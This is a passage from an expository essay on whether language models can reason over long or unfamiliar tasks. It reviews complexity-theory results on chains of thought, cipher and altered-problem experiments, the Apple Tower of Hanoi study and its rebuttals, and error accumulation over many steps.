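A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some program can solve it in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input length. Sorting a list, finding the shortest route on a map and solving linear equations all qualify. Factoring, which the left-to-right predictor in Cao and Vempala's example could not solve, is not known to be solvable in polynomial time.

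Their proof builds a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape, the transformer uses attention to look up the most recent token that records a write there. It can then calculate the next token from that symbol and the machine's current state.

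The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling the model's internal numbers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion under different assumptions. They showed that written steps let transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision solve inherently serial problems.

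The number of steps can be impractically large. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² steps means a million written tokens and n³ means a billion. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much a real model can take in at once. So a chain of thought doesn't give a real model unlimited memory, though a laptop's memory is also limited.

### What a model can represent and what it learns

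If a proof shows that no setting of a transformer's internal numbers solves a task, then no training will find one, but even when a proof shows that such a setting exists, training may not find it. Merrill and Sabharwal make this second point about their own constructions, and they leave open how well reinforcement learning would teach models to use written reasoning steps.

Experiments by He and colleagues include two clear examples of training failing to find a solution that exists. One task resembles the five-object puzzle but lies inside TC0, so a transformer of some fixed depth could in principle solve it without writing anything. Their models answered only a quarter of the cases correctly on lists of 128 moves. In another experiment, models learned to write down only some of the intermediate orders, so they had to combine several moves between written orders. All of these models did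 no better than guessing. Even two-layer models had followed about eight moves in a single pass, so combining two is well within reach, and the failure must come from training.

Written steps can also make a task learnable. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which a few hidden bits of the input determine the answer and some of the answers in the training data are wrong. The rule is easy to represent, but cryptographers believe no efficient method can find it from such examples. Earlier work by Malach and by Joshi and colleagues showed that training data with short reasoning traces can make such functions learnable.

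Larger models trained for general use also fall far short of the theoretical maximum. He and colleagues described the 60-order task in words as a series of rotations of an object, and gave it to Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight, although a model that writes down each orientation could in principle follow thousands of rotations.

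### A ceiling for answers without a chain

He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the highest accuracy that any circuit of a given depth and size can reach on it. They have to fix the depth and size because, at any one input length, a large enough circuit could store all the answers. A transformer that runs a fixed number of times is a circuit of this kind, so it can't exceed the ceiling, whatever its training. If the usual assumption about NC1 holds, the ceiling on the 60-order task approaches 1.7%, the accuracy of random guessing, as the list of moves gets longer.

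This definition also covers systems that reason without visible text. Some experimental models feed a vector of internal numbers back into the network instead of a token, or run the same block of layers several times. If the number of these hidden steps is fixed, the ceiling still applies. If it grows with the input, the hidden steps can replace a written chain. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof by Saunshi and colleagues that a transformer that repeats its layers can perform any deterministic computation a chain of thought can, using as many repetitions as the chain has steps. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, don't help on serial tasks because their content is fixed in advance, so they can't carry a result from one pass to the next.

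Diffusion language models draft a whole passage at once and refine it over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the same ceiling applies to them if the number of rounds is fixed. This bears on LeCun's proposal to abandon autoregressive generation, because on a long serial task, a diffusion model with a fixed number of rounds can do less than an autoregressive model with a long chain of thought. It can match the autoregressive model only if the number of rounds grows with the length of the task, and then its successive drafts act as a chain of thought.

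For most practical tasks, nobody knows the ceiling. When He and colleagues replaced the chains of four open reasoning models with filler, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, dropped by 52 to 60 percentage points. They interpret the remaining accuracy as the share of problems the models can solve without serial computation. But these models had been trained to rely on a chain, and might have kept more accuracy with different training. The rotation test also suggests that low accuracy without a chain doesn't prove a low ceiling. Without their chains, the Qwen3 models did no better than guessing on the 60-order task, but they did equally badly on two related tasks that have a ceiling of 100%.

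### A small memory can replace a long context

A chain of thought also helps a model remember. Gaitonde and colleagues studied this with an artificial language in which a tree generates every text. A value at the root passes down through the branches, changing at random along the way, and the values at the tips form the text. The upper branches resemble the topic of a document or the structure of a chapter, because they influence many words without appearing in the text.

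Gaitonde and colleagues study models that can use only part of what they have already written. They prove that, without reasoning, this part must grow in proportion to the whole text, or the text will lack the overall coherence of the real language. In one version of the language, each branch of a tree must have a different colour from its parent. For certain ratios of branches to colours, a model with limited context almost always produces a text that no correctly coloured tree could have generated, even though each part looks fine by itself.

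A model with a working memory can generate the language perfectly using memory proportional to log n. It only has to store its position in the tree and the values on the path from the root to that position. In the researchers' first experiment, each text had 6,561 values, and the tree had eight levels below the root. The position takes about 13 bits, and the eight values above the current tip take 8 bits because each is +1 or −1. The model therefore needs only about 21 bits, whatever it has already written.

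Transformers that wrote such notes closely matched the overall statistics of the language with a context of only 64 tokens. Those without notes matched them less closely as their context shrank. In the colouring version, models with notes almost always produced valid texts, while short-context models without notes almost never did.

However, the researchers inserted the notes into the training data, so the models never had to discover what was worth remembering. Natural language may also compress less neatly than a regular tree. And the problem comes from a short context, not from a fixed number of layers, so a model that can see its whole text doesn't face it.

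### Planning without writing

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps current models can carry out without writing them down, which a proof about very long inputs doesn't establish. They used Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs and asked models only for the first node on the one path that leads to the goal, the step that a model can't look up from the path so far.

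They trained each model on paths of a single length, so it couldn't learn short paths first and build up to longer ones. Training rewarded only the correct first node. They credited a model with a given depth if it did significantly better than guessing (p < 0.00001) for at least one number of paths.

| Model | How it learned the task | Most planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
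| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Further training | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off | Solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's success with three steps qualifies Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding that next-token training fails completely on this task. But scale helped very little, since GPT-4o is vastly larger and managed only two more steps. Larger models mainly got better at handling many paths at once. The small transformer couldn't learn four steps even when it was given more layers, up to 32.

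Other results show that this limit comes from how the models learned, and that a single pass can carry out more steps. Models trained on five-step paths could handle paths of up to eight steps, although models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. In earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long searches learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass.

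Writing out the path backwards from the goal made the task easy, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had found. With the path written this way, Xu and colleagues' models solved graphs that needed 20 steps, the most the researchers tried, after only 20 training updates. The training text spelled out the method, so the models only had to copy a procedure rather than invent one.

The figures for the strongest models are rough. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on only 100 examples per setting and tested both OpenAI models on 100 graphs each. They couldn't train GPT-5.4, so its seven steps are a minimum. Star graphs also lack the hints that a real plan might have along the way.

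### Which version of the argument survives

These results support a ceiling for models that have to answer without writing out reasoning steps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no amount of data will let a transformer with a given number of layers follow five objects through every list of swaps. Adding layers raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A transformer of the same size trained on any other objective would have the same limit, so next-token prediction isn't the cause.

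The results refute the claim that drawing one token at a time prevents a model with a chain of thought from doing long serial reasoning. The repeated draws make such reasoning possible, because each one carries a result into the next pass. But the proofs assume that every written step is correct, so they show what a model can compute without showing that it will do so reliably. To have a 90% chance of following 1,000 swaps without a mistake, a model that never corrects itself must get fewer than about one step in 9,500 wrong.

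## Experiments that vary how probable the right answer is

Some procedures, such as decoding a message with a known key, work the same way on ordinary sentences and on nonsense, so anyone who follows them correctly should do about equally well on both. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do worse on the nonsense. They argued that training to predict internet text affects a model even when a task has only one correct answer, so the model should do better when that answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common online.

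### How a likely answer gains an advantage

The argument starts from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the largest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

In decoding, the first factor measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. Only one answer fits, so a perfect decoder gives every other answer a fit of zero, and the second factor makes no difference. A network that has learned the code imperfectly also gives some weight to near misses, so it can choose a near miss made of common words over the right answer.

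One of the codes that McCoy and colleagues used moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Because 13 is half of 26, the same shift also decodes the message: A and N change places, B and O change places, and so on. One test sentence was:

*V jvyy abg tvir hc rira sbe n zbahzrag.*

The answer is "I will not give up even for a monument." GPT-4 wrote "moment" instead of "monument".

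Suppose "moment" is 100 times as likely as "monument" at the end of that sentence, and the model gives "monument" a fit of 0.9 and "moment" a fit of 0.05. Multiplying each word's relative likelihood by its fit gives 0.9 for "monument" and 5 for "moment", so the model writes "moment" about 85% of the time. If more training lowers the fit of "moment" to 0.001, its product falls to 0.1 and the model correctly writes "monument" 90% of the time. The model has learned the code better, but its preference for common words hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models calculate the two factors separately.

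### What GPT-4 could decode in 2023

A shift cipher has 25 possible shifts, and a person who can decode one can decode them all. But some appear online far more often than others. Forum members hide puzzle hints with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for a textbook example. In a large sample of web text, a shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

McCoy and colleagues told each model which shift to use and gave it an example. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. The researchers also varied how probable the correct answers were. They took likely sentences from a news site. To make unlikely ones, they replaced some of the words with improbable ones and then shuffled most of the sentence, which produced answers such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

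| Task | Common task or likely answer | GPT-4 | Rare task or unlikely answer | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a news sentence | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Decode a shift of 13 | News sentence | 51% | Shuffled sentence | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | News sentence | 97% | Shuffled sentence | 53% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
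| Calculate a function of x | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

In the fifth row, the function that GPT-4 could sometimes calculate converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers serves as a control for sorting words, because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, but mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not in itself hard for the model.

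The mistakes also match the prediction that the second factor decides the answer when the fit gives a model almost no information. GPT-4 had hardly learned to decode a shift of 10, and its answers at that shift were often famous quotations that had little to do with the message. It decoded one sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

McCoy and colleagues say they are claiming only that some versions of these tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. They mostly asked models for the answer straight away. When they had GPT-4 decode step by step, its accuracy rose considerably, but common shifts and likely sentences remained easier.

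### The same tests on o1

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. If the habits came only from next-token prediction, training for correct answers might have removed them.

With o1, the gaps between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, it correctly formed 100% of acronyms from first letters and 99.9% from second letters. But differences can be hard to detect when scores are near 100%, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On ordinary sentences, it decoded ciphers that shift letters by 12 and by 13 about equally well, but on less likely sentences it did better with 13, the more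 common shift.

On all four tasks that varied how likely the right answer was, o1 still did better when it was more likely. In the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely. GPT-4 had scored 13% and 51%, so o1 was much better on both, but the gap between the least and most likely sentences had grown from 38 to 45 percentage points.

Whether the bias shrank depends on how one measures it. A sentence counts as correct only if every word is. If a sentence has 12 words and mistakes are independent, GPT-4's scores imply an error rate of about 15.6% per word on unlikely sentences and 5.5% on likely ones. For o1, the rates are about 6.1% and 0.7%. The gap per word therefore fell by almost half, while the gap per sentence widened. In relative terms, though, the new training helped more on likely sentences, where it cut the error rate per word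 by a factor of eight, compared with less than three on unlikely ones.

OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but reports its length in tokens. On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more of these tokens when the right answer was unlikely. It also used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, and more for a shift of 12 than for 13, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 used similar numbers of tokens. A model that can write out its steps may therefore use more computation on an unfamiliar task without making more mistakes.

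McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the remaining bias. The model may drift towards common text while it writes its chain of thought, or it may favour plausible-looking answers when it chooses between several lines of reasoning. Favouring plausible answers is often sensible, because someone decoding a real message can check their work by seeing whether the result makes sense. That check doesn't work when the correct answer is a shuffled sentence.

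### Ciphers on later models

It is hard to find a full repeat of these tests on the models of 2025 or 2026. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, come closest, with shift ciphers made from English words and from invented ones. They gave GPT-4o 25 texts of each kind per shift. These are its results when it was free to answer in any format:

| Task | Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
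|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding | Invented words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding | English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding | Invented words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

When decoding, GPT-4o wrote out what each letter became and did fairly well even with rare shifts. When encoding, it gave only the answer and almost always failed with rare shifts. The difference is very large, but it can't be attributed to the written steps alone because decoding and encoding are different tasks. Invented words remained much harder than English ones.

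Musawi and Lu also ran less thorough tests on two reasoning models. QwQ-32B, a small open model, encoded only 20% of the English texts correctly with a shift of 3. It failed to decode any invented words, often because it kept reconsidering results that weren't English until it ran out of tokens. DeepSeek-R1 was tested on only one text of invented words, which is too little to establish an error rate. It decoded the text correctly but failed all five attempts to encode it, usually by swapping or changing a letter or two near the end of a word.

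Musawi and Lu conclude that the models rely on memorised material. However, every program that GPT-4o wrote to solve the ciphers ran correctly, whatever the shift or the text. Musawi and Lu think the model may have memorised the program too, but a system that can run its own code could still solve the ciphers easily.

Better instructions also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method that automatically generates task instructions, which brought larger gains on uncommon shifts than on common ones. The instructions also improved the results of some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at its low setting. The paper suggests this may be because the instructions spell out what to do when the count passes the end of the alphabet. If so, the models could already handle uncommon shifts better than their results with a plain request had shown.

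### Altering problems that models know

Another way to test for habit is to take a familiar problem and change a detail. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave models tasks under their usual rules and under altered ones. For example, Python numbers the first item in a list 0, and the altered task was to work out what a program would do if counting began at 1. McCoy and colleagues report that models reliably did worse under the altered rules. They see this as a special case of their own finding, because the usual version of a task is also the common one.

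In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. This gave them 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. A model that reasons from the logic of a problem should do about as well on the new versions as on the originals.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the model's scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Some models may have seen the original questions in training, as the researchers suggest, but the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The 21 results are also not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If the numbers in those questions happened to be slightly easy, every model would have scored higher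 on them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the spread of scores across the 50 tests as a sign of fragile reasoning. The best and worst scores of Google's Gemma 2 9B were more than 12 points apart, and those of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15. Chance alone could produce gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores are typically about 18 points apart. The gap would be somewhat smaller if some questions were much easier than others, but a spread of 12 to 15 points is still weak evidence of fragile reasoning.

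Their most striking result came from adding a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell sharply for every model tested, by more than chance can explain. It fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, and o1-preview also declined significantly.

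The researchers take this as evidence that the models match patterns instead of understanding the mathematics. School problems rarely contain a number that the solver should ignore, so using every number is a good rule for predicting their solutions, and pupils learn this convention too. But the models didn't seem to drop the habit easily. Some improved little after being shown eight solved versions of the same question that left out the distracting remark, although others improved a great deal, including some that had done worse on the ordinary questions. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and only o1-mini and o1-preview were reasoning models, so the scores are weak evidence about the reasoning models trained since.

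### Chains of thought on unfamiliar combinations

Nobody outside the companies knew exactly what the models in these studies had seen in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on an artificial language made of short strings of letters. The language has two basic operations. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end of the string. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. For example, shifting the letters of APPLE gives NCCYR, and moving the first letter to the end then gives CCYRN.

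On combinations that had appeared in training, the models were right 100% of the time. On new combinations they almost always failed:

| What was new in the test | Correct chain and answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| A combination of two operations the model had practised | 0.01% |
| One of the two operations | 0% |
| Both operations | 0% |

Only the second row is good evidence against reasoning. In the last two rows, the model had never seen what one of the operations does, and a person who had never been told would fail too. In the second row, the models had practised each operation in both positions, and only the pairing was new. They wrote the intermediate string correctly every time and then gave the wrong answer. In another test, models that had learned to shift the letters before moving the first one were asked to do the reverse. They got every answer right but always wrote the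 wrong intermediate string. Both orders give the same result, so the models could repeat the steps they had learned and still get the right answer. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the steps before it followed the instructions.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" on problems unlike those in the training data. They support this with a theorem that bounds the error on new data by the training error plus a term that grows with the difference between the two sets of data. But an upper bound can't show that a model will fail, because a model that had learned the true rules and never made a mistake would satisfy it too. As printed, the theorem also can't be right for every trained model, because one that memorises its examples can have no training error and still fail on new cases from the same source.

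The models also learned the new combination quickly in further training, even when only about 15 in every 100,000 examples used it. A model that could only replay stored chains would need far more examples, since each string has its own answer. The small models had apparently learned the operations but not that they could be combined freely, and their training data, with so few combinations, did little to teach them that.

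Models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) behaved similarly. Zhao and colleagues infer that the difference between training and test data matters more than scale. But they enlarged the models without making the data more varied, whereas developers of general-purpose models usually increase both. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B followed the same trends after further training on the artificial language. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure how far a question is from a commercial model's training data. Without such a measure, it is easy to explain any result by assuming that the problem was familiar if the model succeeded and unfamiliar if it failed.

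### When a bias would become a ceiling

These experiments directly test the stability that Højer's account of reasoning requires, and the models often fail them. Changing a shift from 3 to 2 or adding a remark about small kiwis doesn't change how to solve the problem, but accuracy can fall sharply. Next-token prediction is a good explanation for much of this, because McCoy and colleagues used it to predict where the failures would occur. People also do better on familiar material. McCoy and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in people than in models, but they didn't test people.

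The same results are evidence that models do more than copy. A shuffled sentence about a jungle of dogs has almost certainly never appeared online next to its encoded version. GPT-4 decoded 13% of such sentences and o1 decoded 47%, so both must have learned something about the code that doesn't depend on the sentence.

The bias would be a ceiling only if models kept some probability on common but wrong answers no matter how much they were trained. None of these studies shows that. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors likewise doesn't show that some error must remain however much a model is trained.

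A defender of the ceiling can reply that there will always be rarer tasks. Original research is rare almost by definition, so better training might only move the point at which models fail. How serious this is depends on whether a model can break a rare task into common steps. Hardly anyone online uses a cipher with a shift of 9, but counting back nine letters from M is ordinary, and GPT-4o decoded most English texts with that shift when it worked letter by letter. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with small models show that knowing the steps isn't enough if a model hasn't learned to combine them. A problem that needs an idea nobody has written down may not break into familiar steps at all, and cipher experiments can't test how models handle such problems.

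## Experiments that lengthen the task

Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes more steps than multiplying two three-digit numbers, but the method is the same. Lengthening a task is therefore another way to test whether a model has learned a method or only patterns that cover familiar cases. Someone who knows the method will make more mistakes on a longer task, but patterns learned from short examples may stop working altogether.

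### Multiplication and Einstein's puzzle

Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on tasks of increasing length in *Faith and Fate* (2023), before reasoning models existed. They drew each task as a graph of elementary steps to count the steps and see which ones a model got right. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. The longer numbers need 16 single-digit products instead of nine, but the extra products alone don't explain the drop. If GPT-4 had the same chance of an error in every product, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 39%.

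Accuracy also fell on Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what pet each person keeps. GPT-4 solved the smallest versions but none with five houses.

Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Its correct answers tended to contain partial calculations that were common in the training data. The researchers concluded that the models match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of composing steps systematically. That describes these models well, but training on short examples did little to favour a method that extends to longer numbers, and different training might have done more.

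### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple applied the same idea to reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles that they could enlarge while keeping the basic rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
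| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

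On the smallest puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached this collapse, their chains of thought became shorter, although most were far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the shorter chains as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well reasoning models can scale.

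In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The first wrong move typically came near move 40 of 255 with eight disks (near move 50, according to another passage of the paper) and near move 100 of 1,023 with ten. But with 12 disks, Claude's first wrong move came before move 50.

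These numbers don't fit a constant error rate. If random mistakes at a constant rate had caused half of the eight-disk attempts to fail by move 40, that rate would be about 1.7% per move. At the same rate, only 58% of five-disk attempts would succeed, far below Claude's near-perfect score. So the chance of a mistake on each move must vary with the size of the puzzle, whereas LeCun's (1 − e)^n formula assumes it is constant. The chance doesn't simply rise with size, since the first mistake came later with ten disks than with eight.

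Length also doesn't reliably predict failure across different puzzles. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it usually failed by move 4 in River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. That explanation would match the effect of familiarity that McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers.

The researchers also put a solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. This didn't help in the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. They see this as evidence that the models have trouble following logical steps, as well as finding a solution. The Tower of Hanoi result supports this view, because the supplied method leads directly to the right moves. The Checker Jumping method is a trial-and-error search that backs out of dead ends, so carrying it out could take far more work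 than writing down the solution.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

The best-known reply is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen had the main idea, ran the experiments and noticed a mistake in River Crossing, while Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, did most of the writing. Lawsen wanted to list Claude as first author, but the preprint server did not allow it. The comment needed corrections after publication, and some of its claims hold up better than others.

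Its main claim was that the models ran out of tokens. The original version assumed that a model would write out the complete list of moves at every step, in which case 64,000 tokens would be enough for only six or seven disks, close to where the collapse began. Readers pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles. Writing the list once takes about ten tokens per move, so eight disks take about 2,550 tokens and the limit comes at 12 or 13 disks. That is well past where the collapse began, so the token limit no longer explains it.

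Lawsen then argued that models choose to stop early, quoting one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some of the failures, but not the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found early in the solution.

They also tested whether random sampling caused the failures. At temperature zero, which removes the randomness, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. The model did slightly worse without random sampling, so randomness can't be the main cause.

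The objection to River Crossing is correct. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original experiment counted every attempt at these cases as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from the revised paper. They point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data and that writing one doesn't test whether a model can follow the steps itself. A model that can run its own programs isn't limited to eight disks in practice, but writing a familiar program is poor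 evidence that it could work out the method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

### Which failures remained

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, which had ten attempts at each setting. To rule out output limits, the researchers asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. The two copies usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

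In River Crossing, by contrast, the model handled
solvable puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take about 200 crossings, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. In the large puzzle, one pair can simply ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no crossing can break the rule. The result shows that a model can follow a repetitive routine for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that the model can search for a difficult solution.

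In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models on 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks. They separated attempts where a model gave up, saying that the task exceeded its capacity, from attempts where it tried and made a mistake. Giving up accounted for 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's. These are the two reasoning models that Apple studied most closely, so Lawsen's explanation was partly right. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed mostly by making mistakes, and giving up accounted for only 5% and 11% of their failures, respectively.

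Further training on successful solutions that contained no complaints about length cut this behaviour by more than half. Igbinedion and colleagues think models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. But they asked for each estimate only after the model had finished, so the data can't show that the estimate caused the model to give up.

Newer models can solve larger puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models on nine kinds of puzzle with numbered difficulty levels. GPT-5 Pro reliably reached level 5 or 6 on most of them, followed closely by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On puzzles with many constraints or several planning steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking usually collapsed between levels 1 and 3. The models got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi and failed earlier on Checker Jumping and Rubik's Cube. These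 models all came out in 2025, and comparable results for models released in 2026 are hard to find. The comparison suggests that models collapse at higher levels as they improve, although even the strongest ones tested still collapsed at some level.

### Carrying out a plan

A model might have the right plan for a long task and still make mistakes carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this problem by giving models the plan and all the facts they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the researchers supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

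All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge and smaller models could already do a single step well.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with totals that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier totals were correct, models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length was part of the problem. Models also made more errors when more of the earlier totals were wrong. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from next-token training, since a model trained to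 predict likely text may follow mistakes with more mistakes.

Larger models were still prone to self-conditioning, but earlier errors did not affect the reasoning models. This is some of the clearest evidence that a weakness plausibly caused by next-token prediction can disappear in a model that writes out its reasoning. Reasoning models could also carry out far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

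Sinha and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested also had the right plan but failed to carry it out. That fits the findings that the models' opening moves were correct and that giving them the method didn't help. It explains less fully why Claude made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Looking up numbers in a dictionary and adding them is simpler than tracking disks, so GPT-5's 2,100 steps don't mean that it could make 2,100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

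### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system made a separate request to the model for every move and gave it only the information needed for that move, so the model never saw a long record of its own mistakes.

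For each move, the system sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. It discarded answers in the wrong format, because a formatting error often goes with a reasoning error. If each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with one another, which is the worst case, the chance that the right answer wins the vote is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose p is 99%. Without voting, the chance of making a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises that chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues report that fairly small models without long reasoning were good enough.

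The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that errors must ruin any long task built from a model's output. The formula holds only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step and the votes are independent. If the model usually makes the same mistake at a certain move, more votes make that mistake more certain to win. The model worked out the new position after each move, but the researchers divided the task into steps, and ordinary software counted the votes and passed on the winning answer. The experiment shows how to carry out a known procedure reliably, but many long tasks are hard because nobody has divided them into small steps.

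### Do agents have a half-life?

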